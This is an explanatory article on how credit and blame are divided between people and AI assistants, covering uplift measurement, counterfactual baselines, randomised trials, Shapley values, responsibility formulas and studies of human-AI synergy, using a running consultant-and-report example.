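# How much of the work is the AI's? Attributing credit between people and AI assistants

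## What it means to say that part of a result is due to the AI

Attributing credit between a person and an AI assistant means working out how much of their joint work is due to each. Most of these assistants are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then draft a report, write software or plan a laboratory procedure on request. Some researchers divide the credit by formula. Some take the AI away from part of a group and compare results. Others go through the record of a session step by step, estimate how long the job would have taken without help, or ask the people who did it. Their answers often disagree, partly because they are not all asking the same question.

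The following invented example is used throughout. A consultant has to write a report, which graders mark out of 100. The consultant would score 40 alone, and the AI assistant would score 50 alone. Together they score 80, and the assistant writes 90% of the words. With neither of them there is no report, so the score is 0. How much of the report is due to the AI?

### Four meanings of the question

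Someone who asks how much of a report is due to an AI assistant may want to know who wrote the words, how much better the report is than it would have been without the assistant, what share of the credit would be fair, or who is responsible for the mistakes.

Production is the easiest to count, and technology companies like to quote it. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI had written all of his code for more than two months and "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company, according to Fortune (2026). In April, Google said AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the output. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also cites a survey by the software company Sonar, in which respondents estimated that AI "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of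 the code they contributed in 2025. The two percentages are hard to compare because a line that a programmer typed with a lot of AI help could count in Sonar's figure but not in Google's.

Even an accurate count of the AI's share would not show how valuable its help was. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, points out that nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a speed-up for engineers, and that the share itself depends on what is counted, such as scripts that someone runs once and throws away. The share and the speed-up can differ widely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the speed-up from AI inside the company at roughly 15–20% in a February 2026 interview, according to a summary by Stellar Moments, a month after Cherny's "pretty much 100%". By October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was saying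 that the percentage was no longer relevant and that the company now tracked productivity and quality, as Fraga (2026) reported in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*.

Uplift, a different quantity, is the improvement in a person's results that comes from having the AI. The consultant scores 80 with the assistant and 40 without it, so the uplift is 80 − 40 = 40 points, or 80 / 40 = 2 as a ratio. Word counts are a poor guide to uplift. An assistant that wrote one paragraph, pointing out a flaw that would have ruined the consultant's argument, could supply 2% of the words and all 40 points. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, notes that a person may write every sentence while the AI shapes the central angle, or the AI may write most of the text while following a plan the person had already made.

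Differences and ratios can leave different impressions of the same facts. A novice who goes from 2 points to 8 has quadrupled the score and still has a useless report, while the consultant has only doubled it. Safety research often uses ratios. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) lists earlier results that include ratios of 2.53 and 1.70 for two older Anthropic models and, in another study, a 4.16-fold gain in novices' accuracy. A 4.16-fold gain could take someone from 5% to about 21% or from 20% to about 83%, so readers need the starting level to know how much accuracy improved.

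The word "uplift" also wrongly suggests that the change is always upward, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers "treatment effect", which may be positive, negative or zero. An assistant that brought the consultant down from 40 to 35 would have an odd-sounding uplift of −5.

Removing the AI lowers the report's score from 80 to 40, but this doesn't make half the work the AI's fair share. Removing the consultant lowers the score to 50, a loss of 30, so the two contributions measured this way add up to only 70 and leave 10 points unassigned. The Shapley value, which the next section works out, divides all 80 points and gives the AI 45. It reflects one idea of fairness, and people who have never heard of the formula have others.

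He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 employees of a large technology company how much authorship a writing partner deserved for various kinds of help. Each respondent was randomly told that the partner was either an AI system or a colleague. Scores ran from −3 (the respondent is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is). An AI that wrote half the text got −0.67, which makes it a secondary author, while a colleague who did the same got −0.16, close to equal. The researchers suspect that phrasing the scenarios as "you" tilted the answers towards the respondent, but both groups read the same phrasing, so it doesn't explain the gap.

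They also found that if the person writes a few sentences and the AI writes the rest, the AI scores +0.59, which makes it the primary author. If the AI turns the person's notes and ideas into cohesive writing, it scores −0.04, which is equal authorship. The consultant's report could fit either description, so even with the word count fixed at 90%, opinion about fair credit depends on where the ideas came from. This agrees with earlier research reviewed in *Who Shaped What?* (2026), in which people did not judge creative contributions by the amount of activity alone.

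The rules hold people responsible for mistakes in work they produce with an AI. The journal *Nature* does not accept language models as authors because authorship carries accountability, and a model cannot be held accountable. If a client loses money over a wrong figure in the report, the consultant answers for it, even if the figure is in the 90% that the assistant wrote. Public opinion is less strict. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) cites work by Formosa and colleagues in which people held a creator less responsible, and less of an author, the more outside help the creator had.

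Ye worries about people who are formally responsible for judgments they don't understand. One case is a peer reviewer who submits objections that a model generated and who could not defend them if the paper's authors replied. A perfect record of who contributed what would show where the objections came from, but not whether the reviewer had thought them through and agreed, which is what the journal or conference needs to know.

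### The counterfactual baseline

Of the four meanings, most experiments try to measure improvement. The uplift of 40 depends on an easily overlooked number, the 40 that the consultant would have scored otherwise. The counterfactual baseline is what people would have produced if the AI, or a particular model, had not been available, and there is usually more than one candidate for it.

Suppose the assistant runs on a new model, and the consultant would have scored 70 with the company's previous model, 78 with a rival company's current model, and 55 with web search alone.

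| Counterfactual baseline | Score without the new model | Uplift as a difference | Uplift as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI and no web search | 40 | 40 | 2.00 |
| Web search only | 55 | 25 | 1.45 |
| The company's previous model | 70 | 10 | 1.14 |
| A rival's current model | 78 | 2 | 1.03 |

All four rows are true of the same report. A firm deciding whether its staff should have AI at all should use one of the top two. A firm that already pays for the previous model and is considering an upgrade should use the 10, because the 40 would overstate the benefit of upgrading. The rival's model is the right comparison for someone asking what would change if this one company kept its new model off the market.

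Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies and found that they used very different comparisons. Some studies allowed the comparison group only basic web search or other non-AI tools, while others gave it human experts or alternative software. One interviewee said the result is "always relative to something", since programmers had editors that completed their lines before they had AI assistants that wrote whole functions. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, safety studies usually give the comparison group basic internet access but no AI. However, search engines now show AI-written answers above their links, so people with basic internet access may still be using AI.

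The choice of baseline affects safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's danger threshold for weapons as "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". A good argument for this wording is that withholding a model protects nobody if anyone can already get the same help elsewhere. But the baseline then rises with every model that anyone releases, and each company can point to the others' releases to justify its own. Suppose four successive releases take the consultant from 40 to 50, 60, 70 and 80. Each adds only 10 to what was available before, and nobody ever reports the total gain of 40. Someone Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

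Sometimes the right baseline is no report at all. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) makes this point about software, noting that people use AI to create apps and services that nobody would have written before. If the consultant would never have written the report without the AI, the comparison is 80 against 0. That difference doesn't represent 80 points' worth of saved labour, though, because the consultant presumably skipped such reports in the past when they weren't worth the time.

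The baseline also depends on the person. A better consultant who scores 75 alone has little room to gain, and a beginner may not know what to ask for. In safety work, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) therefore argues that uplift should be defined by an explicit model of the risk. There is no single baseline to subtract until an evaluator specifies who is attempting the task and with what resources.

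### Why researchers assign people at random

Once the consultant has written the report with the assistant, nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what the same consultant would have written that week without it. Researchers therefore compare groups. They recruit, say, 200 consultants and use a coin toss to assign each one to work with or without the assistant. Each of these conditions is an arm of the experiment, and the one without the assistant is the no-AI arm. Because the toss doesn't depend on anyone's talent, experience or mood, the two arms will be much alike on average, including in respects that the researchers never thought to measure. If one arm then averages 80 and the other 40, the assistant is the likely cause of the difference, apart from some chance variation that shrinks as the groups grow.

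Comparing the consultants' scores before and after they got the assistants does not show how much of the improvement is due to the AI. They averaged 40 in January, got the assistants in March and averaged 80 in June, but they also had five months of practice and perhaps easier clients. If a group without the AI would have risen from 40 to 55 over the same months, the assistant accounts for 25 of the 40 points gained. Who gets the assistant matters too. If a manager gives it to the people with the worst January scores, some of them had merely had a bad month and would have recovered anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If the manager lets people volunteer, the keen ones come forward, and they may have been improving already. A January score cannot separate any of these causes from the AI, which is why *Principles and Guidelines* states that a measurement before the treatment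 is no substitute for a randomised control group.

Even a randomized study can understate the uplift from an assistant. It measures the effect of offering the assistant, so if half of the consultants never open it, an effect of 40 points on those who do becomes an average of 20. People in the no-AI arm may also use a commercial assistant at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns of such use and contrasts it with drug trials, where the control group can't easily get the drug.

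### Who needs the answer, and which errors hurt

An estimate that is too low is a particular danger for evaluators at AI companies and government institutes, who have to judge whether a model makes a dangerous task feasible. Suppose the consultant's report were instead the plan for such a task, and the plan worked only with a score of 75 or more. The person scores 70 with the previous model and 80 with the new one, so an uplift of 10 points, which would look modest in office work, makes the task feasible. If a flawed trial puts the new score at 70 as well, the evaluators will pass a model they should have stopped.

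There are reasons to expect trials to underestimate how much a model helps people do harm. The practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' interviews explained that a trial can test only a few routes to a harmful goal, so finding no uplift on one of them doesn't rule out the rest. Students or professionals stand in for real attackers, who don't sign up for experiments. A trial also measures how well people use the model now, but safety often depends on how well they will use it after a few more years of practice. An overestimate may lead the company to restrict a harmless model, which deprives its customers of a useful tool. But the company can lift a restriction after a better study, while it may be unable to undo the harm from a release.

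For employers and the economists who measure productivity, errors in either direction matter. Suppose an assistant must add 20 points per report to cover its fees and the time consultants spend checking its work. If the true uplift is 40 and a study finds 15, the firm cancels a tool that was worth more than it cost. If the true uplift is 15 and the study finds 40, the firm buys a tool that loses money, and may promise clients deadlines that its staff can't meet. An economist who bases a growth forecast on either study will carry the error into the forecast. The average is also the right measure for them, because a firm with 500 consultants gets the gains and losses of all 500. An evaluator, by contrast, could run a trial in which the average participant scores far below 75 and still have to worry about the two who passed it.

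## Dividing credit by formula: marginal contributions and the Shapley value

The obvious way to measure a partner's contribution to joint work is to subtract the result without that partner from the joint result. Economists call this difference the partner's marginal contribution. For the consultant's report, the marginal contributions are 40 points for the AI assistant and 30 for the consultant, which leaves 10 of the 80 points unassigned.

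The pair's next task is a sales forecast, which neither can do well alone. The consultant, who knows the client's business but little statistics, would score 20. The assistant, which knows statistics but nothing about the client, would score 10. Together they score 90. The score would fall by 70 points without the assistant and by 80 without the consultant, so their marginal contributions sum to 150, more than the 90 points they scored together. A firm that paid each partner by marginal contribution would have money left over after the report but too little for the forecast.

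### Why marginal contributions rarely add up

Write v(H) for the score of the human alone, v(A) for the AI alone and v(HA) for the two together. The marginal contributions sum to

[v(HA) − v(A)] + [v(HA) − v(H)] = v(HA) + [v(HA) − v(H) − v(A)]

The last bracket is the interaction, which is the joint result minus the sum of what each partner achieves alone. It is 80 − 90 = −10 for the report and 90 − 30 = 60 for the forecast. These are the amounts by which the two sums differ from their totals.

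The report's interaction is negative because the partners overlap. Either could have summarised the client's accounts, so removing one of them doesn't lose the summary, and it counts towards neither contribution. The forecast's interaction is positive because 60 of its points exist only when both partners are there. Removing either one loses all 60, so they count towards both contributions. The contributions add up to the total only if the interaction is zero, as when two people do separate halves of a job that don't affect each other, which is seldom the case in a long conversation between a person and an assistant.

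Charity evaluators, who call the same quantity "counterfactual impact", have argued about this for years. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. If either had not existed, the other would still have invented it, so each has a marginal contribution of zero to something of enormous value. By contrast, *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes four organisations that are all necessary for a benefit x. Each has an impact of x, but the impact of the four together is x, not 4x. As the post argues, this only seems paradoxical. Each organisation's impact is measured by what would happen if it alone left, and those impacts need not add up to the total. This becomes a problem when someone wants to divide the credit into shares, for a bonus pool or for a claim that the AI did a certain percentage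 of the work.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to calculate shares that always sum to the total. A partner's contribution depends on which partners have already joined, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order of joining.

Two partners can join in two orders. If the consultant starts the report, the consultant brings 40 points and the assistant then adds 40. If the assistant starts, it brings 50 and the consultant adds 30. The consultant's average is (40 + 30) / 2 = 35 and the assistant's is (40 + 50) / 2 = 45. As a formula, the human's Shapley value is

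φ(H) = ½ v(H) + ½ [v(HA) − v(A)]

and the AI's is the same with H and A swapped. The formula has another form, φ(H) = v(H) + ½ × interaction, which Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, reads as a bargain: each side keeps what it could have had alone, and they split the gain from cooperating equally. On the report they split a loss of 10, and on the forecast a gain of 60.

| | Consultant alone | AI alone | Together | Interaction | Marginal contributions (consultant + AI) | Shapley values (consultant + AI) |
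|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 40 | 50 | 80 | −10 | 30 + 40 = 70 | 35 + 45 = 80 |
| Forecast | 20 | 10 | 90 | 60 | 80 + 70 = 150 | 50 + 40 = 90 |

For n partners, the value of partner i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of partners in S. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly that group arrives before i. The formula needs a score for every possible group, which means three scores for a pair and 1,023 for a team of ten. Even for a pair, few experiments measure all three.

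Shapley's averaging is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, which *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) sets out. The shares must sum to the joint result (efficiency). Partners who add the same amount to every group must get the same share (symmetry). A partner who never adds anything must get nothing (dummy). If a result is the sum of two parts, such as a mark for analysis and a mark for writing, each partner's share of the whole must be the sum of their shares of the parts (additivity).

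The proof for two partners splits the forecast into three imaginary jobs: one worth 20 whenever the consultant is present, one worth 10 whenever the assistant is present, and one worth 60 only when both are. The assistant is a dummy in the job worth 20, so the consultant gets all of it. Likewise, the consultant is a dummy in the job worth 10, so the assistant gets all of that. The partners are interchangeable in the job worth 60, so by symmetry and efficiency they get 30 each. By additivity, each partner's credit is the sum of their shares, which is 20 + 30 = 50 for the consultant and 10 + 30 = 40 for the assistant.

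The proof also shows that the equal split comes from symmetry, not from any measurement of how much the consultant contributed to the 60 points. The formula uses only the partners' scores, and in that job the scores are the same. A consultant who spent a week correcting the assistant gets the same 30 points as one who typed a single sentence, provided the scores match. Sempere illustrates this complaint with a character called Peter Parasite, who hears of a good project and only telephones the person who then pays for it and does all the work. If both were necessary, Peter gets half the credit.

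### What the AI scores alone

The assistant scores 50 working alone on the report, but it doesn't write anything until someone asks, so that score depends on the prompt. Suppose the 50 comes from pasting in the client's email. With no prompt, the assistant scores 0, and the consultant's Shapley value rises from 35 to 60 while the assistant's falls from 45 to 20. With a careful two-page brief, the assistant might score 65, which would put the consultant at 27.5 and the assistant at 52.5. But if the consultant wrote that brief, the 65 is not a solo score. Each point added to the assistant's solo score moves half a point of credit from the consultant to the assistant, so the choice of prompt can favor either one. The assistant's marginal contribution stays at 40 because it depends only on what the consultant can do with and without the assistant.

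Engineers who build teams of AI agents have a similar problem assigning credit to the agent that gives the orders. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a system in which a planner hands out jobs to workers. A worker's credit is the score of a run minus the score of the same run with that worker removed. The planner's credit is not measured but set by convention at a fixed fraction of the average of its workers' positive credits. The paper presents the workers' credit as an approximation to the Shapley value, but this credit is a worker's marginal contribution to the full team, which can differ widely from the Shapley value. For the forecast, this method would give the assistant 70 points, while its Shapley value is 40.

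*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes calculating each agent's share of the credit from a single run, without testing every group. Its first experiment compares the method with ordinary Shapley values on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with a marking scheme. Three agents each solve a separate part of the problem, and the researchers designed the task to have no interaction between them. Without interaction, an agent's solo score, marginal contribution and Shapley value are all the same number. Agreement between the two methods here would therefore be little evidence that the new one works for an assistant and a person who rewrite each other's paragraphs.

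### Who counts as a partner

Suppose the consultant and the assistant build an app that scores 90, and neither could have built any of it alone. Each gets 45. The assistant's maker then releases a version that runs as two agents, a planner and a coder, and the app needs both. Now the consultant and the two agents get 30 each. The consultant has lost 15 points of credit for the same work on the same app, while the two agents together get 60. If the AI ran as ten necessary agents, the consultant would get about 8.

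The Shapley value makes a group's credit depend on whether we count the group as one partner or several, which Sempere lists among its shortcomings. *Shapley values* gives an invented example in which an Indian state vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity's reminders raise that to 35%. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one partner, but only about 45,000 if the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary.

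The AI might also not be a partner at all. The consultant's laptop was necessary too, and nobody gives it a third of the credit. An essay on the philosopher Derek Parfit's arguments, *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), compares paying someone $100 to deliver life-saving medicine with paying a robot $100 to do it. If we share credit with people but not with machines, the donor who hires the robot has done twice as much good, which is absurd. For the app, the consultant's credit is 90 if the AI is a tool, 45 if it is one partner and 30 if it is two. Sempere suggests fixing the list of partners in advance and giving any group the sum of its members' shares. That stops people from gaming the list, but someone still has to draw it up. A contract can do this for royalties, but a public statement that AI did half the work means very little because it has no such list behind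 it.

A substitute also changes the answer. Suppose a rival's assistant could have built the app with the consultant equally well. If the two assistants count as separate partners, the consultant gets 60 points and each assistant gets 15, even though the rival assistant had nothing to do with the app. The marginal contribution of the assistant that the consultant used drops to zero, because the other one was available. With three interchangeable assistants, the consultant gets 67.5 and each assistant gets 7.5. Credit shifts towards whoever is scarce, as it does in Sempere's example of an employer with several equally good applicants for one job.

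### Credit for the road not taken

In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) ask whether credit for the version of a work that its creator chose can depend on the versions the creator did not choose. They consider a creator who can produce a result in several ways, each drawing on different people's contributions. For instance, a programmer can use an existing library or write the same feature from scratch.

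They prove that under Shapley's four conditions it can't. The only fair rule is the Shapley value of the version that actually exists, so if the game describes the app as the consultant built it, the unused assistant gets nothing and the other two get 45 each. (The 15 is still a valid measure of what the three could have produced, and the theorem lets people set up the game that way.) The result holds even if additivity, which they consider hard to defend, is replaced by a weaker condition under which overlapping contributions earn no extra credit.

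They also prove that a rule of this kind can't reliably encourage the creator to choose the most valuable version. For example, the consultant working alone writes a report worth 40 points and gets credit for all 40. With the assistant, the report is worth 80, but the consultant's share is 35. A consultant paid by Shapley value should therefore refuse the assistant, and the client gets a report worth half as much. The consultant's share falls below the credit for working alone whenever the interaction is negative. In the paper's own example, the creator chooses between a nearly worthless version made alone and a valuable version that is entirely another person's work. The first earns the creator a little credit and the second earns none, so the loss to everyone else can be arbitrarily large.

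Doron-Arad and Mossel show that dropping both additivity and its weaker version removes the conflict. One rule that works splits the credit equally among everyone who contributes to at least one possible version. The consultant would then get 40 points for the joint report and 20 for the solo one, and so would use the assistant. But the assistant would also get 20 points for the solo report, to which it contributed nothing. An employer who wants to pay for contributions and also encourage good use of AI has to give something up.

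### Explaining one result

A firm may want to know why one particular report went badly. The scores described so far can't show this because they are averages over many reports. Several researchers have adapted the Shapley value to single events.

*The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (Sharma, Li and Jiao, 2022) bases its version of the Shapley value on a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each part of a system depends on the others and on chance. The researchers keep the chance factors as they were on the day being explained, reset the inputs to their values on an ordinary day in every combination, and average the effect of resetting each input. They used the method at Microsoft to explain sudden changes in how many advertisements a search system matched to each query.

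Their simplest illustration is a computer system that crashes when its load reaches 0.9. Three inputs can add 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 to the load. All three switch on and the system crashes. The 0.9 input could have caused the crash alone, and the other two could have caused it together. The formula gives two-thirds of the crash to the 0.9 input and one-sixth to each of the others. If the 0.5 input had been off, the 0.4 input would have got nothing, because it could not have crashed the system without the 0.9 input. An input's share can therefore change with what else happened, even if the input itself behaves the same way.

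Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, use the idea to separate skill from luck when they train software agents by trial and error. In their test, an agent's first choice leads to one of two places. In one, its last choice decides whether it wins, and in the other, a coin toss does. When an agent wins by coin toss, their method correctly gives it no credit for its last choice, because that choice didn't affect the result.

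The method replaces the action it removes with a counterfactual baseline, which could be a random action, the action of some fixed reference agent, or whatever the same agent usually does. Comparing the consultant's decisions on a bad report with random ones would make almost any consultant look very good, whereas comparing them with what the consultant usually does would show whether anything unusual went wrong.

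*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition* (2024) takes a single action and divides its effect among the agents through whom it spread, using simulated settings that include the treatment of sepsis. This would suit office work, where the damage from a wrong figure the assistant suggests on Monday depends on what the consultant does with it by Friday. But these methods rely on replaying events or on knowing the equations behind them. A researcher can reset an AI model and run it again, but can't make a consultant forget the assistant's draft. Sempere noted the same obstacle when trying to score human forecasters.

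### From credit to blame

If the wrong figure costs the client money, the question becomes who is to blame, which computer scientists have studied separately. Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004 that a person's responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch sides before one voter's choice mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority has a responsibility of 1.

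Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner added beliefs and the burden of acting differently in 2018. Suppose the consultant thinks that an unchecked draft has a 30% chance of containing a serious error, and that checking would cut this to 10%. Not checking then raises the risk by 0.2. The formula reduces this figure to allow for the extra time checking takes. If checking takes 2 more hours, and the scale for weighing extra time is set at 10 hours, the blame is 0.2 × (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.16. The beliefs needn't be the consultant's own. A drunk driver may sincerely think it is safe to drive, but we can judge the driver by what a sober person would have believed.

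The 2018 formula works badly for groups. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen at a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish anyway, so each does too, and the formula makes each almost blameless because stopping would have changed nothing. Friedenberg and Halpern instead work out the blame of the whole group from what it could have achieved by coordinating, and at what cost, then divide that blame among the members by Shapley value. In another example, a bill fails because five of a committee's seven members vote against it. The group's blame is about 0.39. A member who could have changed her vote at a cost of 2,000 gets about 0.07 of it, and one with the same beliefs whose cost was 500 gets 0.12.

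Some philosophers would refuse to divide the blame. Friedenberg and Halpern cite a 1968 argument by Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew. The flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine, and no ingredient accounts for a particular share of it. On that view, the shares needn't sum to the total, so efficiency fails, and the Shapley value, which requires efficiency, doesn't apply.

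Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that under such methods whoever contributes more to a task may get more of the blame. This is a good reason not to reuse the assistant's 45 out of 80 as its share of the blame for a wrong figure. The objection is less convincing against Friedenberg and Halpern, whose formula is based on what each member could have done to prevent the outcome rather than on how much each did. Their second committee member gets more blame because she could have changed her vote more easily.

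Qi and colleagues propose an alternative for systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. In one of their case studies, a language model grades essays. Suppose a good essay gets a failing mark. If a teacher grading without the AI would have got it right, the error was avoidable, and the AI and whoever designed the flagging are responsible. If the teacher would have failed the essay too, the error was inevitable. In that case, the teacher is responsible if the AI flagged the essay. If it didn't, the AI and the designer are responsible, even though flagging the essay would not have changed the mark, because a trustworthy AI should have flagged it.

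An advantage of the scheme is that nobody's blame grows with the amount of work they did. But applying it requires knowing what the teacher would have decided alone, which is as hard to observe as any other counterfactual. It also gives a strange result in a case that is common among people who rely on an assistant's drafts. Suppose the AI flags an essay and shows the teacher its tentative mark, and the teacher, who would have been right alone, is swayed into giving the wrong one. By the paper's definitions that error was avoidable, so the AI and the designer are responsible, although the AI asked for help and the teacher made the final decision.

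### Which number should guide a decision

Sempere wants people to use Shapley values to decide what to do, as well as to share credit afterwards. In one example, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to donate. They can jointly fund a project that needs both donations and does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that does 10. If they try to maximise their marginal contributions, both choose the joint project, since each can claim all 15 units, and the total is 15 instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximising Shapley values would lead them to choose the separate projects.

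The philosopher Toby Ord replied that this works only while both are still deciding. If Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project, Alice can add 15 units by joining him or 10 by going elsewhere, so she should join. A simple use of the Shapley value would favour going elsewhere. Sempere answered that a donor who always adapts to other people's commitments encourages them to commit first and steer the donor's money to their favourite causes. That is a fair worry about donors who watch each other, but Alice should still join once Bob has paid.

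Parfit's own examples are less damaging to the Shapley value than *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* might suggest. In one, you can either join three others to save a hundred lives, which needs all four of you, or save fifty by yourself. Dividing the hundred equally gives you 25, so you would wrongly go alone. The Shapley value also counts the fifty you could save without the others, which gives you 62.5 for joining, so you would rightly join. Parfit had also argued that we must sometimes consider the effects of what we do together, but later wrote "I now believe that the mistake was mine" in *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft that defends judging each act by its own consequences.

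A firm deciding whether to keep its AI assistant is in Alice's position after Bob has paid, because the consultant is already on the payroll. It should compare the assistant's cost with its marginal contribution, which is 40 points for a report and 70 for a forecast. Suppose the assistant costs the equivalent of 42 points per report. Its Shapley value of 45 suggests keeping it, but the firm nets 80 − 42 = 38 with it and 40 without, so it should cancel. If the assistant costs 50 points per forecast, its Shapley value of 40 suggests cancelling, but the firm nets 40 with it and only 20 without. Sempere's method gives the right answer in both cases if it counts only partners whose involvement is still undecided. The assistant is then the only partner, and a single partner's Shapley value is its marginal contribution. The Shapley value is more useful for negotiating the price. A seller who knows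 that the assistant adds 70 points to a forecast could charge nearly that much, and the firm should still pay. The Shapley value would instead split the gain from cooperating equally, which is one idea of a fairer deal.

Marginal contributions can lead to bad decisions when several people use them separately. If a firm has two interchangeable assistants, each has a marginal contribution of zero, and two managers who each cancel one will leave the consultant with none. The Shapley value doesn't reliably prevent this kind of mistake. Davidmanheim (2023), in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, called it "indisputably correct" where people cooperate, with vaccine development as the main example. In the comments, tobycrisford and Vasco Grilo worked through an example with three teams, each with a 50% chance of producing something worth 8 at a cost of 2. Each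 team's Shapley value is positive, at 1/3, so all three go ahead, for an expected net gain of 1. If they had talked to each other and sent only one or two teams, the expected net gain would have been 2. The managers should also talk to each other, and compare what the firm gets with both assistants, with one and with neither.

A Shapley value could badly mislead someone judging whether a model is dangerous. Suppose an attack needs a person, a model, a supplier and a laboratory. The model's Shapley value is a quarter. If the attack also needed a courier, the model's share would fall to a fifth, and with enough accomplices it would look negligible. Withholding the model would still stop the attack, so its marginal contribution is the whole attack. But if a rival company's model would do equally well, each model's marginal contribution is zero. A regulator with authority over both companies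 should consider the two models together, since the attack fails if neither is available.

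## Experiments that test the person alone, the AI alone and both together

Most experiments with AI assistants have two arms, one with the assistant and one without. For the consultant's report, such an experiment would measure the uplift of 40 points. Adding a third arm, in which the AI does the task alone, would give the assistant's own score of 50. A researcher can then calculate what the consultant adds, 80 − 50 = 30 points, and use the Shapley formula to split the credit, with 35 points for the consultant and 45 for the assistant.

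Including the third arm can also reverse the advice on whether to pair the consultant with the assistant. If the assistant alone scored 90 instead of 50, a two-arm experiment would still show an uplift of 40, and a manager would conclude that the two make a good team. But the client would get work scoring 10 points higher from the assistant alone.

### Synergy

Synergy is the joint result minus the better of the two results achieved alone. For the report it is 80 − 50 = 30, which is less than the uplift because the assistant scored higher alone than the consultant did. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) contrast synergy with a gain over the person alone, which they call "human augmentation". One experiment in their review used the same set-up for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. The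 AI was right 73% of the time on both of these tasks.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant's report | 40 | 50 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | 14 | −4 |
| Bird pictures | 81 | 73 | 90 | 9 | 9 |

The AI helped people with the hotel reviews, but they would have done better if they had accepted all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

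In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive conditions for synergy on yes-or-no decisions by tracking who was right in each case. If the person always keeps an answer that both gave, the pair beats the AI only when the person corrects more of the AI's wrong answers than they overrule of its right ones. This gets harder as the AI improves. If an AI is right on 95 cases out of 100, a person who corrects three of its five errors but wrongly overrules four of its right answers lowers the score to 94, even though those four are only about 4% of the AI's right answers. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found a "dominance trap", in which a large AI lead made people less likely to correct the AI at all.

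Percentages of right answers need some care before they go into the Shapley formula, because guessing also gets some answers right. When the task is writing a report, the starting score is 0, since with neither partner there is no report. But if the task is spotting fake hotel reviews and half of them are fake, a coin toss would get 50% right. The people get 25.5 of the 69 points if we count from 0, but only 0.5 of the 19 points above chance if we count from 50.

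### The average across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported results for the person, the AI and the pair, which gave them 370 comparisons. To combine scores, error rates and other measures, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. On average, the pairs did 0.64 better than people alone and 0.23 worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone.

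Synergy varied with the type of task, averaging −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference is statistically significant, but the positive average comes from only 34 comparisons and the true value could be zero. The researchers suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in that people can hand to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then picked an answer. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

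Synergy depended even more on which partner was better alone. It averaged +0.46 when the person was better and −0.54 when the AI was, as we would expect from the arithmetic of rescued and spoiled answers.

The overall −0.23 comes mostly from older kinds of AI that made predictions or classified things, and about 85% of the comparisons involved decisions, so it may not hold for other systems and tasks. The review also left out tasks that one partner can't do alone, where working together might help most. The comparison is also biased against the partnership, because the higher of two noisy averages tends to be the luckier one. If the person and the AI would each really average 50, and each measured average has a standard error of 5 points, the higher one will be about 53 on average, so synergy will look about 3 points too low. The bias is small in large experiments, or when one partner is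 clearly better.

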